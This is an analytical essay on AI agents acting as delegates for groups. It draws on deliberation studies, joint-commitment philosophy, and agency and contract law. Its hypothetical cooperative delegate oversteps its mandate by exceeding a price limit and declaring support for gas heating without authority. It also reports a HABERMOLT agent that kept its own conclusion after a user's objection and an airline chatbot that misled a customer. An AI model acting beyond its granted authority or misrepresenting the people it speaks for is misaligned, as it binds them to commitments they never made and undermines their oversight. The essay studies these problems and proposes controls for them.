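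The board could have prevented the dispute without foreseeing it, for example by telling the delegate to ask before agreeing to anything that would still bind the cooperative after the next annual meeting. That instruction would also cover many gaps in the mandate that nobody has noticed yet.

### Testing whether an agent decides as the person would

The households might worry less about silences if they could show that the delegate usually chooses what they would have chosen. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something like this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They call an AI agent that takes part in a group decision for someone a "digital representative" and define a good one by its effect on the outcome.

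The obvious alternative would be to require the agent to respond to every situation exactly as the person would. Jarrett and colleagues find this too strict, because much of a person's wording makes no difference to what the group decides. They also find it too weak as a way of evaluating agents, because small differences can compound as a discussion goes on. They therefore compare the outcome when people take part with the outcome when agents replace some or all of them:

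$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here π* is how the people behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves with agents in it. The group's procedure τ turns this behavior into an outcome ω, and f gives the probability of each outcome. Q gives the value of the outcome to each participant, and 𝓛 measures the gap between the two sets of average values. The maximum scores the agents on their worst case among the procedures and valuations considered, and a perfect set of representatives scores zero.

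The score therefore depends on which procedures one considers. A delegate that knows what the households think about price, but not how long they want to be bound, could represent them perfectly while every contract runs for one year, but poorly once a supplier offers a ten-year contract.

The researchers used data from the Habermas Machine, the system that drafts group statements. The data covered 1,662 rounds of discussion with 2,290 UK participants in groups of three to five. The researchers gave language models the question, a participant's written opinion and the draft statement, and trained the models to write that participant's critique of the draft. They then tested the models on 462 people whose texts were not in the training data.

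In one round about a wealth tax, a participant accepted that some tax should be mandatory but feared that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The larger trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft, but that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave the country. Without this training, the same model questioned the need for the tax at all.

The researchers then replaced one critique, or every critique in a group, with the agents' versions and had the machine revise its statement. The participants' estimated agreement with the statement fell little or not at all with the trained agents, while it fell significantly with the untrained ones. This is encouraging, but another model estimated the agreement, and no participant rated the new statements. The agents also started with an advantage, since the participants had already written their own opinions.

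Another result shows a weakness of judging by outcomes. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one critique, a language model acting as judge rated the resulting statements as roughly equally close to the original, whichever agent had written the critique. They think this is probably because the machine disregards outlying critiques. If so, an agent could misstate a dissenter's view without affecting the outcome. Similarly, if agents had voted on behalf of the nine households that opposed the delegate, and had wrongly voted yes for all nine, the resolution would still have passed.

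### Better bargains and satisfied participants

Other experiments measure whether people do well with a delegate, or whether they like how it represents them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 participants play a trading game in 81 groups of three. The players exchanged colored chips, which were worth different amounts to each of them, over nine turns. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

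- An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change.
- A Coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. When asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the Advisor and 19% chose the Delegate. Yet groups earned more with access to the Delegate, which added an estimated 8 percentage points to the roughly 54% of possible gains from trade that groups without AI had achieved in an earlier study. The Advisor and the Coach made no clear difference. The p-value for the Delegate's effect was 0.033 before correction for three comparisons and 0.10 afterwards, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by calling it significant.

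The game tests bargaining skill more than adherence to a mandate. The researchers assigned each chip a value, so the players' goal was a number the agent could try to increase. The households never put a value on being free to change suppliers in three years, and a delegate that treats a low price as their only goal will give up that freedom to get one.

Players' use of the Advisor is more informative about mandates. When they asked it for an offer, they changed the offer before sending it 29% of the time. They made the trade smaller in 49% of these cases and larger in 37%. Zhu and colleagues regard such changes as a filter that loses some of the gains, although they admit that cautious, balanced trades may build trust in ways the game doesn't reward. Either way, players often didn't want to send the offer the AI had proposed, and a Delegate would have sent it. The researchers suggest a compromise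 in which the agent's action takes effect after a waiting period unless its user stops it. Under that rule, the board might have had two days to stop the ten-year contract before it reached the supplier.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking people whether an agent spoke for them. They recruited 746 participants, matched to the US population on characteristics such as age and political affiliation. Each went through three processes, in random order, for dividing a budget among four AI policy priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and argued on their behalf in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a discussion.

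On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 with the single system. By these ratings, the agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5-point gap between the single system and direct participation, a little over half. The paper reports that they closed 68% of the gap, which is consistent with the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire.

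Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. This is useful evidence, but people can miss errors in how someone represents them, especially on topics they had hardly thought about before the interview. One participant had a different complaint, that the agent "was steamrolled."

An agent can state a person's view correctly and still lose the argument for reasons unrelated to the view. In 5,947 further discussions, language models played the represented people as well as the agents, and the researchers varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence on the final budget when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence.

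A second set of 6,000 simulated discussions, with agents from a single family of Google models, shows how large these effects are. The researchers scored the similarity between a simulated person's preferred budget and the group's final budget from 0 to 100. The score averaged 75.0 for the person's own group and 68.8 for groups where the person had no agent, so having an agent added about six points. Telling the agent to state the preferences in numbers added about 2.5 points. If each of the 40 households had its own agent, households that wrote better instructions could get more of what they wanted, even if every agent was equally faithful.

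### Why a correct prediction doesn't settle anything

Suppose the board tests the delegate on 50 past decisions, and the delegate predicts the majority's choice every time. It then predicts that the households would accept a ten-year contract. This is good evidence of how they would vote, but they haven't voted. Similarly, a woman who knows how her husband will vote still can't cast his ballot. A principal has to give authorization himself, and accurate predictions of his choices don't replace it.

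Authority doesn't depend on accuracy either. A person authorizes an agent on a platform like HABERMOLT by signing up for it, even if it then predicts her views badly.

A result can also match what people want when nobody represented them. In another of the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, groups of agents wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents in 1,000 simulated discussions. Each simulated person named the rule they most wanted and later checked whether a policy included it. They found it 90% of the time in their own group's policy and 69% of the time in the policy of a group they had no part in. Most of the matches would therefore have occurred without representation, presumably because many of the simulated people wanted the same popular rules.

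What someone would have decided can also depend on whether they took part. In the study with humans, participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change may be people answering the same question differently the second time, but the difference between the two processes was statistically significant. If an evening's discussion would change the households' minds about ten-year contracts, a prediction based on their earlier opinions describes a view they would have given up.

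People also seem to care about more than accuracy. How accurately participants thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. Jarrett and colleagues designed their representatives to simulate group decisions and don't recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

A group can still choose to give predictions authority, but how much authority they have depends on the wording of the resolution. The households could resolve that the cooperative accepts whatever the delegate predicts they would choose. The prediction then settles the cooperative's position even if it is wrong. Or they could resolve that the cooperative accepts whatever they would in fact choose, and that the delegate should work out what that is. A wrong prediction would then fall outside the mandate and settle nothing. The second resolution protects the households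 from wrong predictions only if someone can find out when a prediction is wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to ask the households.

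## Withdrawing the authority and correcting the record

When the households compare the delegate's statements with their own views, they may find that it has taken a position most of them reject. They can then end the delegate's authority to speak for them, drop the position, or try to get out of commitments that outsiders have relied on. These are separate tasks, but a board that has suspended the delegate can easily believe it has done all three.

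### Why suspending the delegate isn't enough

Suspending a delegate doesn't undo the preferences it set for the group. If the delegate chose the fixed price in March and the board suspends the delegate in April, the cooperative still prefers the fixed price in May. On Gilbert's account, a group's belief lasts until all the parties agree to give it up. Andersen (2017) uses this feature to examine whether collective beliefs can slow change in science.

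Commitments to outsiders can also outlast the delegate's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarizes US law on acting for others, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent, in law someone who acts for a principal, has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that it has authority. Revocation ends actual authority as soon as the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

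*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems. A principal who has presented a system as authorized still has to honor its dealings with anyone who acts in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation.

The Ninth Circuit (2017), a US federal appeals court, dealt with a similar problem involving a human lawyer. The lawyer had made a settlement offer for a client named Roberts and then received an email asking him not to dismiss the case until they had talked. The other side accepted the offer with no reason to think he had lost his authority. The court didn't decide whether the email had revoked that authority, because the other side could accept the offer either way. So if the delegate makes the supplier an offer on Monday and the board suspends the delegate on Tuesday, the supplier may still be able to accept on Wednesday.

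The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, include a comparable rule, which Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces. Under the Principles, an agent also keeps the authority to do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. If this covers software at all, a suspended delegate could still order an emergency repair when the boiler fails in January.

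### Taking back what the delegate said

The board also has to choose the right way to undo a statement. Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* distinguishes annulment, retraction and amendment. People annul an act when they discover it never had the effect it seemed to have, as with a wedding conducted by a fake priest. They retract an act that did have its effect, and amend one by adjusting its content or strength. If the delegate agreed to pay 63,000 euros a year, the board should tell the supplier that the agreement never had the cooperative's authority. If the delegate chose the fixed price within its mandate, the board can only retract the choice. If the delegate wrote that the cooperative would never accept a variable price, the board could amend "never" to "not this year."

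A retraction takes effect only from the time it is made. Amnesty International gave Aung San Suu Kyi an award in 2009 and withdrew it in 2018, because she hadn't spoken out about atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The withdrawal didn't change the fact that she had held the award for nine years. The secretary general who signed the withdrawal wasn't in office in 2009, but Caponetto thinks this doesn't matter, because Amnesty was the speaker both times. The board can therefore retract what the delegate said for the cooperative, even though no director said it. But it can't honestly tell the supplier that the cooperative never preferred the fixed price, because that would be a false denial.

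A retraction also has to reach the people who heard the original statement, or at least those it mattered to, so a note in the minutes isn't enough if the supplier never sees it. Caponetto adds that some retractions work only if the audience accepts them, as when the parties to a contract agree to end it. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats retractions in general as proposals that others can reject. It is hard to see why a supplier's refusal should keep the cooperative preferring a fixed price, though the refusal matters a great deal if the cooperative has signed a contract.

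A group can also take back a statement without changing its mind, just as a boss can cancel an order and still want the work done. If the board tells the supplier to disregard the reply about the fixed price, but the treasurer keeps planning around that price and the board keeps seeking it, the cooperative still prefers the fixed price.

### Who can suspend the delegate

People can drop their personal decisions whenever they like, but Gilbert argues that the parties to a joint commitment can, by default, rescind it only together. Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* illustrates this with José and Marta, who are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta can object that he should have got her agreement first. By contrast, Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop whenever she wants because they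 both understood that from the start.

Without some prior understanding, the default would require all 40 households to agree to end the delegate's authority, so one household that liked the delegate could keep it in place against the wishes of the other 39. The resolution avoids this by letting the board suspend the delegate. The general meeting can presumably also end the delegate's authority by majority vote, since the households' commitment to abide by the meeting's votes covers votes to end that authority as well as votes to grant it.

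However, the power to suspend the delegate doesn't automatically include the power to drop the positions it has taken. The cooperative's board can do both, assuming the board itself can also take positions on heating. Another group's board might only have the power to instruct and suspend its delegate. Such a board should tell the delegate to withdraw the position before suspending it, because it can't instruct a suspended delegate.

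A single household can't end the delegate's authority unless the rules allow it, and neither can a single director if the board decides by majority. The cooperative could give every household this power, but then any of the nine households that opposed the delegate could use it on the first day. A more practical rule would let any household pause the delegate for two days, until the board can meet.

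Computer scientists face the same question when several parties authorize one AI agent. *VERA* (2026) represents the authorizations as a network. When someone removes a link, only the agents that can no longer trace their authority to a valid source lose it. If each household had authorized the delegate separately, one household's withdrawal would not stop the delegate, because the other authorizations would remain valid. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an alternative, group delegation, which is valid only if a set number of people approve it. If the delegate needed the continuing approval of 21 households and began with the support of the 31 that voted for it, it would lose its authority when the eleventh withdrew.

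A household that knows the password could also just switch the delegate off. This would stop the letters but leave the authority intact, so if a neighbor switched the delegate back on, its replies would count as before. The household might still have done the right thing, for instance if the delegate was about to sign a ruinous contract and no director answered the phone. Gilbert allows that people can be justified in going against a joint commitment that nobody has rescinded.

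It is unclear how many people share Gilbert's view of rescission. In one of her examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, and Ned secretly decides to go only halfway. Olive then tells a friend that their intention is to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks Olive is right. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that they stopped sharing this intention when Ned changed his mind.

*Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (Michael and Butterfill, 2022) tested the example on 92 people. In this version, both hikers had secretly decided to turn back. Participants rated the accuracy of Olive's statement at 2.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.56 when neither hiker had changed plans. Simpler wording produced much the same result with 91 other people. This counts against Gilbert's view, though some participants may have marked Olive down for insincerity, since she knew she was going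 to turn back. Michael and Butterfill also mention an earlier study whose results suggested that people feel obliged to tell a partner they are leaving but not to ask permission. A critic objected that the study used different wording for the two questions, asking whether people "should" tell their partner but whether they "have to" ask permission.

Bratman's view is harder to accept for a group with formal procedures. If the cooperative lost its preference for a fixed price whenever enough households privately changed their minds, neither the supplier nor the board could tell from the minutes what the cooperative preferred. In practice, a cooperative also depends less on such intuitions than two hikers do, because its written rules can settle who may end what.

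### Authority that nobody reviews

The board can suspend the delegate at any time, but it may never consider doing so. In that case, the delegate's authority may rest only on an old vote and no longer on the households' acceptance. For Gilbert, the old vote is enough until someone with the power to rescind it does so, whereas Pettit's account requires the households to be knowingly going along with the arrangement now.

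Unless the households could also realistically stop the delegate, their silence is not good evidence that they are going along with it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses AI proxies that use people's online accounts, also requires continuing authorization. It argues that if people could not effectively revoke that authorization, the arrangement would begin to resemble a transfer of the account to someone else.

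Ten years after the vote, 25 of the 40 households may be new. The delegate could still have authority, because the newcomers accepted the existing resolutions when they joined. But if the board last reported on the delegate nine years ago, it would be misleading to say that the present households accept what the delegate does.

A delegate may never have been suspended simply because there was no need. More informative checks are whether a household could find out within a day what the delegate told the supplier last month, and whether the board has ever discussed keeping the delegate.

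Without review, the end of the authority can also go unnoticed. Under the rules the American Law Institute summarizes, an agent loses its actual authority when circumstances change so much that it should realize the principal would no longer want it to act. A human negotiator who heard that the cooperative was installing a heat pump would stop negotiating for a new boiler. An AI delegate might continue for months if nobody told it about the heat pump.

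### How often people correct their agents on HABERMOLT

Low and colleagues measured how often people correct an AI system that speaks for them. On HABERMOLT, their public platform, an agent interviews its user and records the user's views in a text document called its memory. It periodically looks for open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion on behalf of the user, who may not know that the deliberation exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, which starts an interview on that topic.

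Agents can propose statements for the whole group, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals two at a time, determines the winner. A proposal that beats each of the others in these comparisons always wins. When someone adds a new proposal, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents adjust their rankings. Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, edit a ranking, or correct the memory. The platform recomputes the winner after each change, so the group's statement can change without a meeting or closing date.

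By May 2026 the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent had ever revised one, even though the platform emails users weekly about one of their agent's recent actions, often one that a language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. The other 83 users' silence is weak evidence that they accept what their agents submitted, because users needn't be aware of most of what their agents do. Some of them may still have read their opinions and agreed with them.

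The agents may have needed more correction than they got. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is." Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The agents may therefore have been writing the text a language model tends to produce about a topic, rather than what their users think.

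This evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 written from memory. People who complete an interview may also hold more unusual views. All the users chose to join an experimental platform, so they may not resemble the members of an ordinary cooperative.

In the 12 cases where users asked an agent to rewrite an opinion, they often wanted to weaken a claim, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting." Others wanted to add a consideration the agent had left out or to simplify the language. Nine of the 12 cases ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favor of world government, and the user gave up.

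Corrections also did not change what an agent had already written in other deliberations. When a user corrects an opinion, the agent usually updates its memory, which affects only what it writes in future. If an agent has misstated a user's view in twelve deliberations and she corrects one, she has to find and correct the other eleven herself. Low and colleagues note that this problem grows as the agent becomes more active. The platform also cannot distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. The difference matters for a group's record because a user who changed her mind once held the view, while a user correcting a mistake never did.

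Low and colleagues compared the platform's group statements with those of nine other methods on ten deliberations. Two language models judged each statement against one that a single model had written from all the opinions. One judge found the platform's statement more representative in 62% of the clear comparisons, and the other in 93%. But the platform's statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how specific and actionable they were. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges found its statements more representative in 26% and 87% of comparisons. Because the judges disagreed so much, the results are weak evidence of whether users would recognize a statement as theirs.

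### The cooperative's position on days 11, 15 and 21

Suppose that on day 12 after the vote, the delegate tells the supplier that the cooperative supports gas heating. Neither the households nor the board had discussed gas. On day 14 the supplier reserves a gas connection for the building, and on day 20 the board suspends the delegate.

| | The delegate's authority | The cooperative's position if the mandate covered the choice of fuel | The cooperative's position if it didn't |
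|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | In force | None | None |
| Day 15 | In force | Supports gas | None, though the supplier believes it supports gas |
| Day 21 | Suspended | Still supports gas, unless the board has also dropped the position | None, though the supplier may still believe it supports gas |

On day 11 the cooperative has no position on gas, because it has the power to take one but hasn't done so.

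If the households had let the delegate decide which fuel to support, the cooperative supports gas by day 15, even if no household has seen the message yet. On the strict reading of Tuomela's account, however, the directors must first learn of the declaration and go along with it. If they first read it on day 20 and objected immediately, the cooperative never supported gas.

Whether the cooperative still supports gas on day 21 depends on why the board suspended the delegate the day before. If the software had become too expensive, the cooperative still supports gas. If the minutes record that the board disagreed with the declaration, the natural conclusion is that the board dropped the position too. The cooperative then has no position on gas, since withdrawing support for gas isn't the same as opposing it.

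In either case, the supplier doesn't know any of this until someone tells it. A letter on day 22 could prevent further reliance, but it couldn't undo the reservation of day 14. Whether the cooperative owes the supplier anything for the reservation is a separate question. The letter should be accurate about the past. If the mandate covered the choice of fuel and the cooperative supported gas on day 15, the board should write that the cooperative no longer supports it. If the mandate didn't cover the choice of fuel, the board can write that the cooperative never supported gas.

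### What makes revocation effective

If a delegate deals with only one supplier, an email on the day of the suspension is enough notice. A delegate that contacts many companies at machine speed is harder to stop because ordinary notice is too slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a registry that records revocations, but whether an entry counts as notice to outsiders depends on legislation. The parties can also agree in a contract to notify each other. The board could include in each of the delegate's messages a link to a page that shows whether the delegate's authority is current. A supplier that ignored that page would find it harder to argue that it had reasonably relied on the delegate.

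The supplier also needs to know whose revocation to believe, since a competitor could send a forged one. The cooperative should therefore decide who can suspend the delegate, such as the chair or any two directors, and give the supplier their names in advance. Suspension should also stop anything the delegate has already started or scheduled, including a message due to go out the next morning. If the delegate has passed work on to other AI systems, their authority should end when the delegate's does, unless they also hold valid authority from another source.

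Expiry dates help because they work even if everyone forgets about the delegate. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a person grants an agent permission for a fixed period and can revoke it early. The cooperative could let the delegate's authority lapse at each annual meeting unless the households renew it, and tell the supplier the date. A household that wanted to keep the delegate would then have to persuade a majority, whereas now the delegate's opponents have to. Old positions would still stand after the authority expired, so the households could resolve that these lapse too unless the board confirms them. Signed contracts would have to be an exception.

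The board can correct only the statements it can find, so for each statement the delegate should record the date, the recipient, the exact words, and the instruction or earlier position it relied on. Suppose the delegate supported gas in its letter of day 12 and, relying on that position, turned down a heat pump on day 17. The board could use the record to trace the refusal to the letter and decide whether to withdraw both. Otherwise, it might retract the support for gas and never learn that the cooperative had turned down the heat pump.

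## Establishing who answers for the result

The supplier reserved a gas connection on day 14 because the delegate had written that the cooperative supported gas. Suppose the delegate had also written that the building would need the connection by winter, and suppose the supplier paid a nonrefundable 4,000 euros for the reservation. The supplier will want someone to cover the loss and probably also to have someone explain the letter. If a person had written the letter, it would be obvious whom to ask for both.

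### What human proxies and their principals answer for

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) treats acting through a proxy as one action made up of two events. The principal authorizes the proxy, and the proxy carries out what the principal authorized. Both act intentionally, so both can be responsible for the result, but he distinguishes two kinds of responsibility.

People who are blame responsible for a past wrong owe an answer for it, meaning reasons that explain or justify what they did. The principal and the proxy normally share this responsibility, because the action needed both of them. For example, if an owner sells a defective house through a real estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, the buyer can blame both. Each answers for the whole sale, not half of it. Someone who couldn't have known about the defect has an excuse.

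Task responsibility is the duty to repair the harm an action causes, usually by paying for it. It falls on whoever counts as the author of the action, which depends on whether the proxy kept to its mandate. Suppose a spokesperson announces, as her company authorized her to, that its products have certain safeguards. If the announcement causes damage, the company has to pay. If she had instead carelessly ignored her instructions, the announcement would count as hers and she would have to pay. The company might also have to pay if it had failed to supervise her.

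Blame and responsibility for payment can fall on different parties. A spokesperson who knowingly makes an unethical announcement within her mandate shares the blame for it, while the company pays. If an insurer covers the payment, the spokesperson and the company are still to blame.

One part of this account seems too generous to principals. Garcia-Godinez imagines a spokesperson who reveals prices because she hasn't heard that her company now forbids her to mention them. He thinks the company may be able to avoid liability, since she acted outside her amended authority. The doctrine of apparent authority seems fairer to outsiders who relied on her, because the company, unlike them, could have prevented the misunderstanding.

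### The shares that nobody bears

On this account, the delegate may not be a proxy, because a proxy must be an agent and accept the role. Garcia-Godinez contrasts proxies with dogs. A dog's owner may have to pay for the damage it does, but the dog isn't the owner's proxy, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything. The owner is responsible for the consequences without being the author of what the dog did. Philosophers and lawyers call this vicarious responsibility.

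We can still ask what would happen to each share of responsibility if the delegate took a human proxy's place:

| | With a human proxy | With an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for authorizing the action | The principal | The principal |
| Blame for carrying it out | The proxy | Nobody |
| Compensation for harm within the mandate | The principal | The principal |
| Compensation for harm outside the mandate | The proxy, and perhaps the principal if it supervised badly | Nobody, unless the principal supervised badly |

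The delegate can write an explanation and even an apology, but it has nothing to lose if the explanation is bad. It also has no money, the same difficulty that arose with Hobbes's rule about unauthorized actors.

The missing compensation is easier to deal with. If the cooperative's relation to the delegate is like an owner's to a dog, the cooperative can owe the supplier 4,000 euros even though it didn't authorize the letter. One reason to make it pay is that the households chose to use the delegate and would have kept whatever it saved them.

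When an AI delegate can't be blamed for a mistake, someone else often can be, because they should have prevented it. The board may have given vague instructions, for instance, or the vendor may have ignored complaints from other customers. But suppose the instructions were clear and the delegate misread them for the first time after a year of accurate letters. A human negotiator who did this would have been careless, but when the delegate does it, possibly nobody has been careless.

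### The speech act responsibility gap

A situation like this may be an accountability gap. A standard example, from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is an elevator that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned. Critics reply that this is just an accident, and that someone doesn't have to be held responsible for every accident.

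In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that this reply fails when a machine talks. Promises and assertions create commitments to particular people. If a man promises to mow his neighbor's lawn and doesn't, the neighbor can complain that he broke his word to her, but a passerby can't. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays has to answer to that friend if it isn't. A negligent driver, by contrast, has to answer to the whole community.

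Löhr thinks that often no one bears such commitments when a chatbot makes the promise, though sometimes someone does. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology because her contract is with Amazon. But Löhr also imagines a future Alexa that gradually adapts to its household. A user tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and the user comes home to cold food. Amazon can reply that the device is working as advertised and is still learning.

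Amazon would have to answer for selling a defective device or one that made racist remarks. But on Löhr's view, Amazon never promised this user anything about his oven. The user has a complaint about a broken promise, but neither the company nor its engineers are the right people to complain to. Calling Alexa a proxy would only attribute to Amazon thousands of promises and claims it never made.

Löhr sees two options. We can accept that chatbots don't really promise or assert anything, which leaves us without words for what they do, or we can broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second. The first seems less of a problem than he suggests, though. People say that a navigation system "told" them to turn left, and they can use it and complain about its mistakes without deciding whether it made an assertion. The second option would also do little for the supplier,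 because calling a delegate responsible wouldn't let the supplier recover 4,000 euros from it.

### Commitments accepted in advance

Unlike Amazon, the cooperative's households voted to let the delegate state their position, so there is a stronger case that they accepted the delegate's commitments in advance.

A person can be answerable to someone for the truth of a claim she has never heard. Suppose a woman selling her car tells a buyer, "My brother knows the car, and I'll stand behind whatever he tells you about it." Her brother says that the brakes are new, and they aren't. The buyer can complain to her in particular, although she never mentioned the brakes. Her commitment to the buyer covers her brother's claim because she said beforehand that it would.

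The commitment view of group assertion supports this reply. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) argues that a group asserts something through a spokesperson when she explicitly states it, presents it as true, and uses her authority to commit the group to it. This commitment requires the group to give reasons for the claim if someone challenges it, and to accept sanctions, such as a loss of reputation, if the claim turns out to be false.

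A cooperative can answer for a commitment, since its board can give reasons and it can lose its suppliers. On a strict reading of the definition, the spokesperson has to make the commitment for the group, and perhaps the delegate can't make commitments. In that case, the households can make the commitment themselves by resolving in advance to stand behind the delegate's replies. The supplier then has what it needs, someone who owes it reasons and has something to lose.

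For this to work, the supplier has to know about the arrangement, as Ludwig's account also requires, because the vote alone commits the households only to each other.

The households also accepted only the replies they authorized the delegate to make. Marsili points out that such authority can depend on much more than the topic. A company's lawyer might be allowed to speak for it only on weekends, or only if he doesn't contradict its earlier statements. Outsiders often can't see these limits, so they can't always tell which replies the group has accepted.

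Finally, a group asserts only what its spokesperson explicitly states. In Marsili's example, a manufacturer knows its e-cigarettes can explode and truthfully advertises that their smoke is safe. It misleads its customers without asserting that the product is safe. If the delegate had written only that many buildings on the street were switching to gas, the cooperative would have made no claim about its own plans, however the supplier understood the letter. The cooperative might still have to answer for misleading the supplier, but not for breaking its word.

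If the supplier asks why the building would have needed gas by winter and nobody on the board knows, the cooperative owes the supplier reasons it can't provide. The cooperative has failed to meet a commitment, but this isn't a gap in responsibility, because the supplier still has someone to complain to.

So authorization in advance closes Löhr's gap for replies within the mandate, provided the supplier knew about it. The gap can remain for replies outside the mandate and for claims the delegate makes on its own behalf. His argument is strongest for consumer assistants, where no group has agreed to stand behind what the assistant says.

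### How the law assigns machine statements

Courts and lawmakers have mostly avoided such gaps by assigning a machine's statements to the people or organizations that use it. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

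Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

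Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that it had been negligent, that he had reasonably relied on the information, and that he lost money as a result. Rivers found that he had shown all of this. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded him 650.88 dollars, the difference between what he paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

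The decision is weak evidence of how a larger case would go. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and didn't provide the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada's liability depended on its carelessness, and the tribunal didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. A company that could show careful testing might have had a better defense.

US agency law also treats the user as responsible, but for a different reason. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between two persons that requires the agent's consent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott explains that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense because it can't have rights or obligations. The law instead treats it as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in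 the same position as with any other faulty instrument.

A mandate could therefore protect a group less if it uses software than if it hires a negotiator. An employer may escape liability when an employee acts entirely on his own account, because that is outside the scope of his job. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable. So if the cooperative's delegate agrees to pay 63,000 euros a year, the cooperative may not be able to argue that the delegate exceeded its authority. Courts could treat the agreement as if the board had typed the wrong number. But DeMott was writing around 2006, and courts may come to find the comparison between software and a fax machine less convincing when the software chooses between tariffs.

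The Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses this problem (UNCITRAL, 2025). UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in 2024 and published it with a guide the following year. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

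Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A supplier that had read the cooperative's resolution would know about the 60,000-euro limit, so it probably couldn't hold the cooperative to 63,000, at least if the board had no reason to expect the delegate to exceed the limit. A supplier that had never seen the resolution would have a better case.

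Because countries may take a long time to pass such laws, a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL drafted terms that businesses can put in their own contracts, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The cooperative could do something similar by having the supplier agree that only the delegate's labeled replies will count.

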